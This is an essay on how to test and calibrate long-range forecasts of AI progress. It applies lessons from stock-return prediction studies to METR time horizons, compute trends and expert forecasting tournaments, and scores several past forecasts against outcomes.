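| Net share issues | 8.15% | −5.07% |
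| Shares as a fraction of all new financing | 9.15% | 2.04% |
| All the predictors together | 13.81% | −139.03% |

Only the model using equity as a fraction of new financing beat the average, and its advantage came from the oil shock of 1973–75. Much of the apparent success of many other models also came from those years, and none did well over the next three decades.

Five-year forecasts were more promising. The ratio of business investment to capital had an R² of 33.99% in-sample and 12.99% out-of-sample. In 1997 it predicted an equity premium of about −1% over the next five years, in logarithmic terms, while the historical average predicted 31%. The actual premium was −23%. The forecasts made in 1998, 1999 and 2000 also beat the average, but all four covered the same fall in the market, so they are closer to one success than four. Welch and Goyal declined to endorse the predictor because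 they had so few observations.

In *A Comprehensive 2022 Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, Goyal, Welch and Zafirov (2024) repeated the exercise with data through 2021. They tested the 17 original predictors and 29 newer ones from 26 papers. More than a third of the newer predictors were no longer significant even in-sample, although the data included the periods in which researchers had discovered them. Half of the rest did poorly out-of-sample. A few did reasonably well on both tests.

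Results from an earlier version, *A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction II*, which used data to 2020, show how little an in-sample fit reveals about the outcome:

| Predictor | Data | In-sample R² | Out-of-sample R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kelly and Pruitt's combination of valuation ratios | Monthly | 3.79% | −2.21% |
| Business investment relative to capital | Quarterly | 3.90% | 2.26% |
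| Accruals (profits not yet received in cash) | Annual | 12.82% | 16.68% |

The first two predictors fitted almost equally well in-sample, but only one passed the out-of-sample test. Comparing the two halves of the record would not have distinguished them, because both slopes shrank by more than half in the later half. The accruals slope grew, which helps explain why that predictor scored higher out-of-sample than in-sample, because the out-of-sample score covers only the later years.

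Even these successes need some caution. Investment relative to capital failed in the annual data to 2005 but passed in the quarterly data to 2020, so the result depends on the period and frequency used. If all 46 predictors were useless, about two would still pass a 5% test by chance.

### Why good fits fail on new data

A real and stable relationship can fail out-of-sample because the analyst has too little data to estimate it. Suppose $k$ predictors together explain a share $R^2$ of the variation in the outcome, and the analyst estimates their slopes from $n$ independent observations. If the rival's average squared error is 1, the model's would be $1-R^2$ with perfectly known slopes. Errors in the slopes raise it by a fraction of about $k/n$, so

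$$R^2_{\text{OS}} \approx R^2-(1-R^2)\frac{k}{n}$$

A single predictor that explains 2% of the variation needs about 50 observations before it can be expected to forecast as well as the historical average. With more than a dozen predictors and 20 years of data, the penalty for estimating so many coefficients is large enough to account for much of the −139% score in Welch and Goyal's table. With seven yearly growth rates, as in METR's record, an AI indicator would have to explain roughly an eighth of the variation in growth before it could be expected to beat a forecast of constant growth.

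A structural break makes forecasts worse after it occurs, whereas estimation error harms them most early on, when there is little data, and fades as the record grows. Welch and Goyal found that their models generally forecast well early and badly late, and took this as evidence that the relationships had changed.

In AI data, a break in the trend can instead make a model look better than it is. When growth sped up in 2024, a constant rate estimated from earlier years became a poor forecast, and any curve that bends upward could beat it. Such a curve may score very well because of that one event, much as the stock predictors' results depended on the oil shock.

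Selection is a separate problem. Researchers tend to publish the predictors that fit, and some fit only by chance. If someone runs independent tests of 20 useless predictors at the 5% level, the chance that at least one looks significant is 64%. That predictor can fail on later data even if nothing in the world has changed.

In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, McLean and Pontiff tested 97 published predictors of which stocks will do better than others. For each predictor, they simulated buying the fifth of stocks with the best predicted returns and betting against the fifth with the worst. Average returns were 26% lower between the end of the original data and publication than in the original data, and 58% lower after publication.

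The 26% decline is an upper limit on the effect of selection and other statistical biases, because some traders may have heard about the research before it was published. McLean and Pontiff attribute the further 32 percentage points to investors trading on the published results. Returns fell most for the predictors with the strongest original results. Luck in those original results could explain this, but so could traders rushing to the most profitable strategies.

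### Whether famous AI charts will disappoint

The larger part of the decline after publication has no direct counterpart in AI forecasting, because traders can't compete away progress in AI. Selection does have one, since forecasters and journalists repeat charts with steep, straight lines and ignore benchmarks with erratic scores. This can happen even if the researchers report all their results honestly.

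An indicator picked for its steady growth can look much steadier than it is. Suppose 20 indicators have equally erratic growth, with seven yearly growth rates for each. By chance, the steadiest of the 20 will typically show only about half of its true year-to-year variation. If that indicator becomes famous, forecasters who use its past errors to set their ranges will make them about half as wide as they should be.

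Selecting charts for steepness would also make later growth slower than the famous charts imply. Growth on METR's chart has instead sped up, with the doubling time roughly halving since METR published the chart. The growth rate was less constant than the original line suggested, but it changed in the opposite direction from the returns in McLean and Pontiff's data, which fell after publication.

An AI indicator may even rise because it is well known, if companies train their models for the tests that investors watch. An analyst can therefore learn most from results that came after an indicator became well known, and from less popular tests. For METR's measure, those later results cover less than two years.

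### The case for predictors that failed

Cochrane (2007), in *The Dog That Did Not Bark*, argued that poor out-of-sample scores do not show that returns are unpredictable. He simulated markets in which the dividend yield did predict returns, then ran Welch and Goyal's test on them. Depending on how persistent the yield was, its forecasts did worse in 32% or 39% of the simulated records than in the real one. They beat the historical average in only about 20% of the simulated records. A true predictor like this one usually fails the test because it moves slowly and the record is too short to estimate its effect precisely.

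Cochrane also had positive evidence that returns are predictable. When the dividend yield is unusually high, it can return to normal only if share prices rise or dividends grow more slowly. In the American data, the yield did not predict dividend growth, which suggests that it predicted returns. In simulations with unpredictable returns, dividend growth was this hard to predict only 1–2% of the time. Hjalmarsson and Kiss later criticized the argument for treating the yield's persistence as known. Cochrane replied in *The Dog and the Straw Man* (2020) that the original paper had tried a range of values.

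Welch and Goyal accept that out-of-sample tests are less likely than in-sample tests to detect a real relationship when the model is correct and stable, but reply that nobody knows in advance whether it is. They also say critics should consider only cases in which the predictor is significant in-sample, since nobody would use it otherwise. In their simulations of a stable relationship for book value relative to market value, this restriction raised the chance of passing the out-of-sample test from 42% to 67%.

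Much of the disagreement comes from mixing two questions. Cochrane asks whether the relationship exists, while an investor wants to know whether they can use it with the data they have. Cochrane agrees that poor scores are a serious warning for the investor. Similarly, if compute growth failed to improve forecasts of AI progress, controlled experiments would still show that compute improves models, but an analyst writing the 2036 forecast would have no good reason to include compute growth in the equation.

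Campbell and Thompson (2008), in *Predicting Excess Stock Returns Out of Sample*, tried to make the predictors usable by ruling out forecasts that made no economic sense. In the early 1930s, for example, company earnings were very high relative to share prices, which should have signalled good returns. But the regression had estimated a negative slope from the earlier data, so it predicted that shares would do worse than safe assets. Campbell and Thompson replaced any slope with the wrong sign, and any negative forecast, with zero. These restrictions never lowered the scores and almost always raised them. In annual data, four valuation ratios and three interest-rate variables then scored at least 2%.

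Campbell and Thompson improved the forecasts further by taking the slope from a simple theory of share values instead of estimating it. For monthly returns, the scores of the valuation ratios ranged from −0.66% to 0.32% with estimated slopes and from 0.24% to 0.97% with theoretical ones. The theory assumes a steady economy and is certainly wrong in detail, but Campbell and Thompson note that "even false theoretical restrictions can be helpful" if they reduce random error by more than they add bias.

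Welch and Goyal were not persuaded, because in their own monthly tests, seven of the 11 predictors that were significant in-sample still had negative scores after the sign restrictions. Whether another succeeded depended on how the restrictions treated 66 months between 1957 and 1963.

Small scores can still be valuable to an investor. Campbell and Thompson calculate that a monthly score of 0.43% could raise an investor's average excess return over the safe interest rate by about a third, because the investor can use the forecast every month. A government planning for 2036 makes far fewer decisions, so it needs a much larger improvement in accuracy to justify a more complicated model.

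Accepting some bias can reduce error when forecasting from AI growth rates. In the earlier example, growth rises from 1.7 to 3 doublings a year, and the analyst has two years of data since the break. Using the new rate gives a typical ten-year error of 3 doublings if that rate lasts and 13 if the old rate returns. The average of the two rates is biased in both cases, but its typical error is about 7 doublings in each. If the two outcomes are equally likely, using the average instead of the new rate reduces the root-mean-square error from 9.7 doublings to 6.7.

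### A test for AI forecasts

The test starts with a copy of the data as they stood on each past date. Current databases are a poor substitute because researchers revise old figures. Welch and Goyal give the example of a predictor that compares consumer spending with wealth and income. Its inventors used the whole record, including data from after each forecast date, to estimate how to combine the three quantities, and the predictor scored 16.78% out-of-sample. When Welch and Goyal recalculated it each year from the data available at the time, it scored −4.33%.

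Adding later models to the ECI affects the estimated difficulty of its benchmarks, and so the scores of earlier models. A test of a 2024 ECI forecast should therefore use an index recomputed from the results available in 2024. For METR's measure, the test should use the estimates METR had published by then, before it changed its tasks and corrected its fitting procedure.

Delays in publishing data matter too. A related version of the spending predictor gave investors a gain worth 0.06% a month if they had its data immediately, but a loss of 0.12% a month if the data took a month to appear.

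*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes subtler leaks. Enron restated several years of its earnings in 2002, and many databases no longer contain the original figures, so a test on those years may use numbers that nobody had at the time. People who write test questions afterwards also leave out subjects that have since become unimportant. A set of AI benchmarks that omits the ones researchers have abandoned would have the same flaw. Paleka and colleagues also warn that language models may contain information about events after their official cutoff dates. Asking a current AI model to choose a curve for the data up to 2023 is not a fair test, because its training data probably covers what came next.

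Before calculating any scores, the analyst should fix the curve, the scale, the choice of models and the rule for handling new versions of a test. The analyst then forecasts from the earliest usable period, adds one observation and forecasts again, as Epoch AI did, until the data run out.

Each set of forecasts should cover several forecast horizons. Let $y_s$ be the base-2 logarithm of the measure at date $s$, and let $\bar g_s$ be its average yearly growth up to then. The score for forecasts made $H$ years ahead is

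$$R^2_H = 1-\frac{\sum_s (y_{s+H}-\hat y_{s+H|s})^2}{\sum_s (y_{s+H}-y_s-H\bar g_s)^2}$$

where $\hat y_{s+H|s}$ is the forecast made at date $s$. The denominator contains the errors of the constant-growth rival.

A method can win over one year and lose over three. Suppose a measure gains 1.5 doublings a year for five years, 3 a year for the next three, and 1.5 a year for three more. One analyst always assumes that last year's growth will continue, while the rival uses the average since the beginning. Both start forecasting at the end of year 5:

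| Forecast horizon | Squared errors, last year's growth | Squared errors, average growth | Out-of-sample R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 4.5 | 5.7 | 0.21 |
| Three years | 51.8 | 28.2 | −0.83 |

Last year's growth rate predicted growth well while the faster period continued. But by the time growth slowed, the analyst had already projected the fast rate three years ahead.

To interpret such scores, it helps to plot the running total of the rival's squared errors minus the model's, as Welch and Goyal did. If the model is reliably better, the line rises through most of the record. If the line rises only once, for instance when reasoning models appeared, the score reflects a single success.

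The analyst should also check how often outcomes fall inside the forecast's prediction intervals. About 80% of outcomes should fall inside 80% intervals, and the misses shouldn't all be on the same side. This check needs a lot of data. Five independent outcomes would all fall inside correct 80% intervals about a third of the time. The analyst would need about 30 independent forecasts to have a good chance of detecting that intervals stated as 80% contain only 60% of outcomes.

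Most tests of AI forecasts contain far fewer independent observations than forecasts, because overlapping forecasts share most of their outcomes and different measures often rely on the same models. The number of separate periods is therefore a better measure of sample size than the number of forecasts.

The more methods an analyst tries, the more luck contributes to the best score. If an analyst compares eight curves, as Epoch AI did, only later data can confirm the winner's score. Welch and Goyal tested a rule that picked the combination of predictors with the smallest errors so far, and its out-of-sample score was −22.50%.

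### The wait for a ten-year result

A ten-year test needs enough early data to fit the method, followed by ten years of outcomes. Epoch AI required at least four or five data points for each curve, which determined the earliest forecasts it could test:

| Measure | Earliest forecast | Separate one-year periods by December 2026 | First ten-year result |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's 50% time horizon | January 2024 | 2 | January 2034 |
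| ECI | June 2024 | 2 | June 2034 |
| Mathematics index | September 2024 | 2 | September 2034 |
| WeirdML V2 index | January 2025 | 1 | January 2035 |

Even in 2034, METR's measure will provide only one test of a ten-year forecast, and a third separate test won't be possible until 2054. Adding more benchmarks won't help much, because they would cover the same decade and mostly the same models. Testing very old AI systems on today's tasks won't help much either, because nearly all of those systems would score zero. Training compute has a longer record. A trend line fitted to data from 2010–2015 could have been tested ten years later, in 2025, but that is also only one test.

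The analyst can still test the 2036 forecast before 2036. Because the forecast assumes a constant growth rate, it serves as the baseline that other methods have to beat. The table shows the leading 50% time horizon it predicts at METR's original doubling time, alongside the prediction from the faster rate since 2023. Both projections start from Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour time horizon in February 2026.

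| Date | Doubling every 212 days | Doubling every 131 days | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2027 | 110 hours | 410 hours | 1.9 doublings |
| December 2029 | 1,200 hours | 20,000 hours | 4.1 doublings |
| December 2031 | 13,000 hours | 940,000 hours | 6.2 doublings |

The 2027 result may not show which rate was better, because the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 alone spans 3.6 doublings. By 2029 the predictions will be far enough apart to distinguish, if evaluators can still measure time horizons that long. The analyst should publish both sets of predictions now, with their ranges, data and code, so that nobody can adjust the method after seeing the results.

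## How AI trend forecasts have scored

When Epoch AI tested its eight curves, it applied methods chosen in 2026 to older data. Forecasts that people published in advance are a stricter test. For a quantity that grows exponentially, we can measure the miss in doublings:

$$m=\log_2\frac{\text{outcome}}{\text{forecast}}$$

A miss of +1 means that the outcome was twice as high as the forecast, and −1 means that it was half as high.

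### Training compute after 2018

Amodei and Hernandez published their 3.4-month doubling time for training compute in May 2018, in an OpenAI post called *AI and Compute*. They estimated the compute used in the largest training runs from AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, to AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program that DeepMind described in October 2017. Compute grew about 300,000-fold over those five years. They gave no range for future growth and did not say how long the trend would last, so the forecast errors below are those of anyone who extrapolated it.

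The table continues the trend from AlphaGo Zero, which used very roughly $2\times10^{23}$ operations. The GPT-4 figure is Epoch AI's estimate, since OpenAI has not published one, and the 2026 figure is a round number.

| Date | Trend | Actual large run | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | $1\times10^{26}$ | $3\times10^{23}$ (GPT-3) | −8.5 doublings |
| March 2023 | $1\times10^{29}$ | $2\times10^{25}$ (GPT-4) | −12.5 doublings |
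| December 2026 | $1\times10^{33}$ | $1\times10^{27}$ | −20 doublings |

The last row shows a million-fold error. Epoch AI, using a longer record and many more models, later estimated that frontier training compute had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, while OpenAI's doubling time implies 11.5-fold growth a year.

The wrong growth rate accounts for only part of the error. A forecast that started from AlphaGo Zero and used 4.5-fold growth would still have been about 35 times too high for March 2023. So of the 12.5 doublings of error, about 7.4 come from the growth rate and 5.1 from the starting point. AlphaGo Zero used an unusually large amount of compute for its time, and language models did not reach the same scale until 2020. Any forecast that starts from the latest record-holder risks starting too high.

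In July 2018 Ryan Carey calculated for the research group AI Impacts that rising costs would end the trend within 3.5 to 10 years. This was a sound upper limit, but growth at the old rate had probably already stopped. An argument about limits can rule out a trend continuing far into the future, but it is little help in predicting the next three years.

### METR's line from March 2025

Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 212 days, with a 95% range of 171 to 249 days, and 21 months of new results have come out since. The projections in the table start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59 minutes in February 2025. Faisal gives a working week for the latest models, which appears in the last row as 40 hours.

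| Date | Leading measurement | At 212 days | At 171 days | Miss at 212 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 4.8 hours (Claude Opus 4.5) | 2.4 hours | 3.0 hours | +1.0 |
| February 2026 | 12 hours (Claude Opus 4.6) | 3.2 hours | 4.3 hours | +1.9 |
| April 2026 | At least 16 hours (early Claude Mythos Preview) | 4.0 hours | 5.5 hours | At least +2.0 |
| November 2026 | About 40 hours | 7.9 hours | 13 hours | +2.3 |

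The first miss could be measurement error, because METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 extends down to 1 hour 49 minutes. Measurement error is less likely to explain the next two, because even the fastest doubling time in the published range gives a figure below the lower bound of the measurement, which was 5.3 hours in February and 8.5 hours in April.

The true misses could be larger for two reasons. A forecast from the long-run trend line would have started below Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon of 59 minutes. METR also warns readers not to treat its results as a complete record of the most capable models, and its list of recent models without a time horizon included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Faulty human task times are a less likely explanation for the misses, since they would also shift the 59-minute starting point.

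A different reading of the same chart did much better. In April 2025 the scenario *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others at the AI Futures Project, noted that time horizons had doubled about every four months since 2024. From the same 59 minutes, that rate gives 4.7 hours in November 2025, 7.9 in February 2026, 11 in April 2026 and 37 in November 2026. The rate was right this time, but nobody could have known that from the fit, which used about a year of data and a handful of models, normally too little to trust.

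*AI 2027* went further than the four-month rate and described progress that kept speeding up, which turned out too fast. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, that progress on the scenario's quantitative predictions had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later revised this to about 75% as more data came in. The February score also depended on the weighting. Averaging over categories of prediction gave 58% to 66%, which they preferred, while counting every prediction equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

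The 2036 forecast can also be checked against its first nine months of results. It predicted 29 hours for November 2026, while the 131-day rate predicted 51. The measured figure was about 40 hours, close to halfway between the two on a logarithmic scale.

### Agent benchmarks at the start of 2026

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (February 2025), Govind Pimpale and colleagues used 38 language models from a public leaderboard to backtest six ways of predicting benchmark scores before making their forecasts. Some methods predicted scores directly from compute or release date, while others first predicted a general measure of ability and then converted it to a score.

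"Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities" predicted future models' Elo ratings from their release dates, then used those ratings to predict scores on agent benchmarks. A model's Elo rating reflects how often people prefer its answers to another model's. One of the benchmarks was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems. The paper predicted that by the beginning of 2026, an agent with only simple supporting software would solve 54% of the problems and the best agent would solve 87%.

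Claude Opus 4.5 was the best model on this benchmark at the time. Anthropic reported a score of 80.9%, six points below the forecast for the best agent. The model scored about 74% on the benchmark's own minimal-agent leaderboard, where every model gets the same basic tools. That was 20 points above the forecast for simple software.

One forecast was a little too high and the other far too low. Pimpale and colleagues had expected elaborate supporting software to add 33 points, but it added only about six or seven because the models had learned to do much of that work themselves. They had warned that their method left out the gains from letting models reason for longer and might be too conservative. Their backtest could not have exposed the problem because the leaderboard consisted mostly of open-weight models' results on question-and-answer tests, while the forecasts were about agents that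 write and run code.

### Forecasts made during 2026

On 14 January 2026, when the best measured model had a 50% time horizon of about five hours, Ajeya Cotra forecast what the longest horizon would be at the end of the year. Extending the long-run trend gave somewhat less than 20 hours. Cotra raised this to a median of 24 hours in case growth had sped up, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40.

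Three weeks later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. METR estimated its time horizon at 12 hours, which meant that more than half of the doublings Cotra had expected for the whole year had already happened. In March Cotra called the forecast much too conservative and guessed that the time horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure it.

With a few weeks of 2026 left, the original forecast looks better than it did in March. The figure of about 40 hours is 0.7 doublings above the forecast's median and at its 80th percentile. If the figure holds, the revised guess was too high by at least 1.3 doublings. METR used new, longer tasks for its November results, so the comparison is approximate, and the true frontier may be higher than anything METR has measured. The comparison is still a useful warning about revising a forecast after one surprising model. The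 estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was very imprecise, and Cotra had said the specific number should not be taken literally.

*METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, estimated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable fraction of compute spending. METR's doubling time in November was 3.6 months, which is also tenfold a year, so the slowdown had not come by then, but the prediction also covers 2027.

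Forecasters can do well over a few weeks by using one measure to predict another. *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) relates general capability scores to METR's time horizons for 19 models, with an R² of 0.977 for the 14 from the reasoning era. On 7 April, before METR had published a result, Donahue estimated a time horizon of 16 hours for Claude Mythos. A month later, METR reported at least 16 hours for an early version of the model. This agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because METR considered its measurements unreliable above 16 hours, and a true value of 30 hours might have produced much the same report.

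### A speed-up that forecasters thought unlikely

Other forecasts come from structural models, which simulate how compute, researchers and AI assistance combine to produce progress. The AI Futures Project maintains one, which its members run with their own assumptions. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), even the most aggressive version from August 2026, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be making overall AI progress at least 1.7 times as fast in November. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues concluded that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast.

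They inferred that number from METR's assessment of Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks from August to October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

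METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If total progress runs at $S$ times its old pace, a simple way to calculate AI's contribution is

$$S_{\text{AI}} = 1 + 0.8\,(S-1)$$

This gives 1.72 for METR's central estimate, close to the figure that Lifland and colleagues used. Other figures from the same assessment give quite different answers:

| METR's figure | Total pace | Pace due to AI alone |
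|---|---|---|
| Central estimate | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| 95% interval | 1.5 to 2.8 | 1.4 to 2.4 |
| Range across choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 | 1.1 to 2.5 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 | 1.3 |

The 80% share is also uncertain, and at 50% the central estimate falls to 1.45. So the event that was very unlikely under Kokotajlo's model happened if the central estimates are right, but may not have happened if they are a little too high.

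METR suggests two possible explanations for the gap between 1.9 for Anthropic and 1.4 for all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent growth, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

METR says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be read in several ways. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR was less sure about the start of the acceleration, and thought causes other than AI had probably mattered more in late 2025.

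Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, provides some indirect support for a large effect by estimating how much faster researchers would need to be to double the pace of AI progress. Progress comes from better algorithms and more training compute. If algorithms supplied half of the old growth, they would have to improve three times as fast to double the total; if they supplied two-thirds, 2.5 times as fast. Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, algorithmic progress rises only with the square root of labour, so speeding it up two to three times requires four to nine times as much effective labour. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times because good ideas become harder to find.

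Anthropic's staff informally reported a figure of about twelve, but people judge this badly. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster when the tools had slowed them down by 19%. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the Anthropic assessment and did not see the redacted material.

The AI Futures Project's model was not the only forecast that was too low. Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Lifland and colleagues have greatly revised their forecasts, and all of them now think AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given such AI a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They say the METR report was the biggest reason for the revision.

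How far a forecaster should move depends on how much they trust the new measurement. Suppose their August model centred on a speed-up of 1.25 times and gave a 4% chance to 1.7 or more, and the November estimate of 1.7 has an 80% range from about 1.2 to 2.5. Averaging the two on a logarithmic scale, weighted by precision, gives about 1.36. To move all the way to 1.7, the forecaster needs other reasons to think the old model was wrong. There were some. Mowshowitz notes, for example, that a system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had included an estimate of at least 1.5 six weeks earlier.

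### Expert panels

For its largest scored test of AI forecasts, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict important events, brought together 169 people between June and October 2022. Some were experts in fields such as AI or nuclear war, and the rest were "superforecasters", who have excellent records on geopolitical questions. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The two groups were about equally accurate overall.

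On AI both groups were too cautious. The institute calculated the probability that each had given to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

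The experts' probabilities were two to four times as high as the superforecasters', but still all below one half. The four failures are also not independent. The same few models improved at mathematics, general knowledge and reading, so a forecaster who underestimated that generation of models would have missed on every row.

Todd (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, which compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress up to October 2026. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. The figures Todd gave in March 2025 for a continuation of the trend were also too low. Company leaders were the main exception. According to Todd, anyone who assumed that what these leaders promised in six months would take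 six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

Forecasters who followed AI closely and looked only a year ahead had smaller errors. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gives the results of a survey about 2025. The combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue growth, and too high on public attention to AI.

Short-term accuracy may not carry over to longer forecasts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the relationship between short-term and long-term accuracy can't be studied until the tournament's questions about 2030 resolve.

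### Whether the misses lean one way

Since 2022, most forecasts that continued an existing trend or averaged experts' opinions have been too low. METR's line, Cotra's median, Greenblatt's range, the AI Futures Project's model and the institute's panels were all too low. If these five forecasts were independent and each was equally likely to be too high or too low, all five would miss in the same direction only about 6% of the time.

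These misses are far from independent. METR's trend line and Cotra's median both missed because reasoning models improved faster than their predecessors. Greenblatt and the AI Futures Project underestimated the same increase in AI's contribution to research, and both misses rest on the same METR assessment. If there were only two separate surprises, they would point the same way half the time by chance. The record therefore gives little reason to raise every new forecast on the assumption that forecasters are always too cautious.

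Earlier and bolder forecasts overshot instead. The 2018 compute trend was much too high, *AI 2027* was somewhat too fast, and company leaders' forecasts were slightly too fast. The forecasts that missed by the most, the compute trend and METR's line, failed because they assumed a constant growth rate, but growth slowed for compute and sped up for METR's measure.

Whether a forecast looks too high or too low can also depend on the outcome the scorer chooses. At 212 days per doubling, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% time horizon of 15 minutes would have grown to about 90 minutes by September 2026, well below the benchmark results. But 90 minutes is more than seven times the 12 minutes that Naam's comparison implies for real work at OpenAI, so the same trend line was much too high as a forecast of that work. Naam puts the time horizons in *AI 2027* at 111 times OpenAI's internal figure and 114 times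 Google's. Kwa and colleagues never offered their line as a forecast of work inside companies, but many readers have used it as one.

### Ranges and the length of the forecast

Stated ranges were mostly too narrow. METR's range for the doubling time did not allow for a change in the growth rate, and the rate did change. The tournament's superforecasters gave the four observed AI outcomes an average probability of 9.7%. Cotra's range, which was meant to contain the outcome 60% of the time, did better, with the outcome on its upper edge.

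A single surprise at the 4% level is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model that makes many predictions will get some of them badly wrong by chance. The AI Futures Project published its comparison because the result was surprising, and a dull result would have drawn less attention. Still, this miss is more serious because the speed-up is central to the model's forecasts of when AI will take over research.

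Errors grew as the forecasts looked further ahead. A constant error in the growth rate makes the forecast error grow in proportion to time, while independent yearly shocks make it grow only with the square root of time. METR's line missed by 1.0 doublings after nine months and 2.3 after 21, which is consistent with a wrong growth rate, but the measurements are far too noisy to rule out independent shocks. The error in the compute trend rose quickly at first, because the largest runs hardly grew between 2017 and 2020, and then rose by about two doublings a year.

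The compute trend is the only one of these forecasts with more than nine years of results, and its miss of 20 doublings is by far the largest. It isn't good evidence of the typical error of a long AI forecast, because it is a single case that people remember for how wrong it went.

### Which forecasts people remember

The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) shows how strongly selection can affect a record. The site tracks what it calls the loudest public predictions about AI. By September 2026, five of its 11 predictions had been settled, and only one of those five had come true. The other four had set dates that were too early, such as the prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

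The ledger suggests that people overestimate AI, while the tournament results suggest that they underestimate it. The ledger's one success is gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance. Bold predictions attract attention and are more likely to be too early, while a tournament panel has to answer whatever the organizers ask. The ledger also has only five results. Even if they were a random sample, one success in five would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 1% to 72%.

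Surveys that fix their questions in advance avoid much of this problem, because they count the dull results as well as the striking ones. In June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* presented new forecasts, including some of METR's time horizons, from a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes wide disagreement within the same panel. The median forecasts for AI progress were low, but a quarter of the superforecasters expected the best models to score at least 60% on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, by 2030. The institute plans to identify the most accurate forecasters on such questions and see what they believe about other topics. The questions in the AI Futures Project's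 survey for 2026 resolve at the end of December.

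## Setting the range for a ten-year forecast

A forecast of 5 million hours for 2036 needs a prediction interval. The interval's width depends mostly on whether the analyst thinks an unusually fast or slow year of progress has lasting effects.

The forecast now starts from the newest result, Faisal's figure of about 40 hours for November 2026. METR's record, counting from GPT-2, covers 7.75 years, which is shorter than the forecast's ten-year horizon.

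### If every miss is temporary

Suppose the logarithm of the time horizon follows a fixed straight line, and each model misses it by an independent amount with standard deviation $\sigma_e$. With $n$ models spread evenly over $T$ years, the error of a forecast made $h$ years past the end of the record has variance

$$\sigma_e^2\left[1+\frac{1}{n}+\frac{12\,(h+T/2)^2}{nT^2}\right]$$

The 1 accounts for the future model's own deviation from the line, and $1/n$ comes from uncertainty about the line's height. The last term comes from uncertainty about the slope and grows as the forecast point moves away from the middle of the record.

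If a trend is fitted to 15 models that typically miss it by half a doubling, the forecast's standard error is 0.59 doublings after one year and only 0.95 after ten. The 95% interval for 2036 then spans a factor of 17, compared with a factor of 12 for METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6, a model it had already tested.

The interval is this narrow because it assumes the trend will not change after 2026. Testing 60 old models instead of 15 would narrow it further, reducing the ten-year standard error to 0.64 doublings, but would not rule out surprises in the 2030s.

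### If shocks accumulate

A random walk with drift treats surprises as permanent. Let $y_t$ be the base-2 logarithm of the time horizon, $\mu$ its average yearly growth, and $n_t$ an independent yearly shock with standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$y_t = y_{t-1}+\mu+n_t$$

The natural estimate of $\mu$ is the average growth so far, $\hat\mu=(y_T-y_0)/T$. It depends only on the first and last values, so testing more models from the middle of the record would not improve it. The increase from about two seconds for GPT-2 to 40 hours is 16.1 doublings, or 2.1 a year. The estimate equals $\mu$ plus the average of $T$ past shocks, so its variance is $\sigma^2/T$.

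The forecast for $h$ years ahead is $y_T+h\hat\mu$, and its error is

$$h(\mu-\hat\mu)+\sum_{i=1}^{h} n_{T+i}$$

Past and future shocks are independent, so their variances add:

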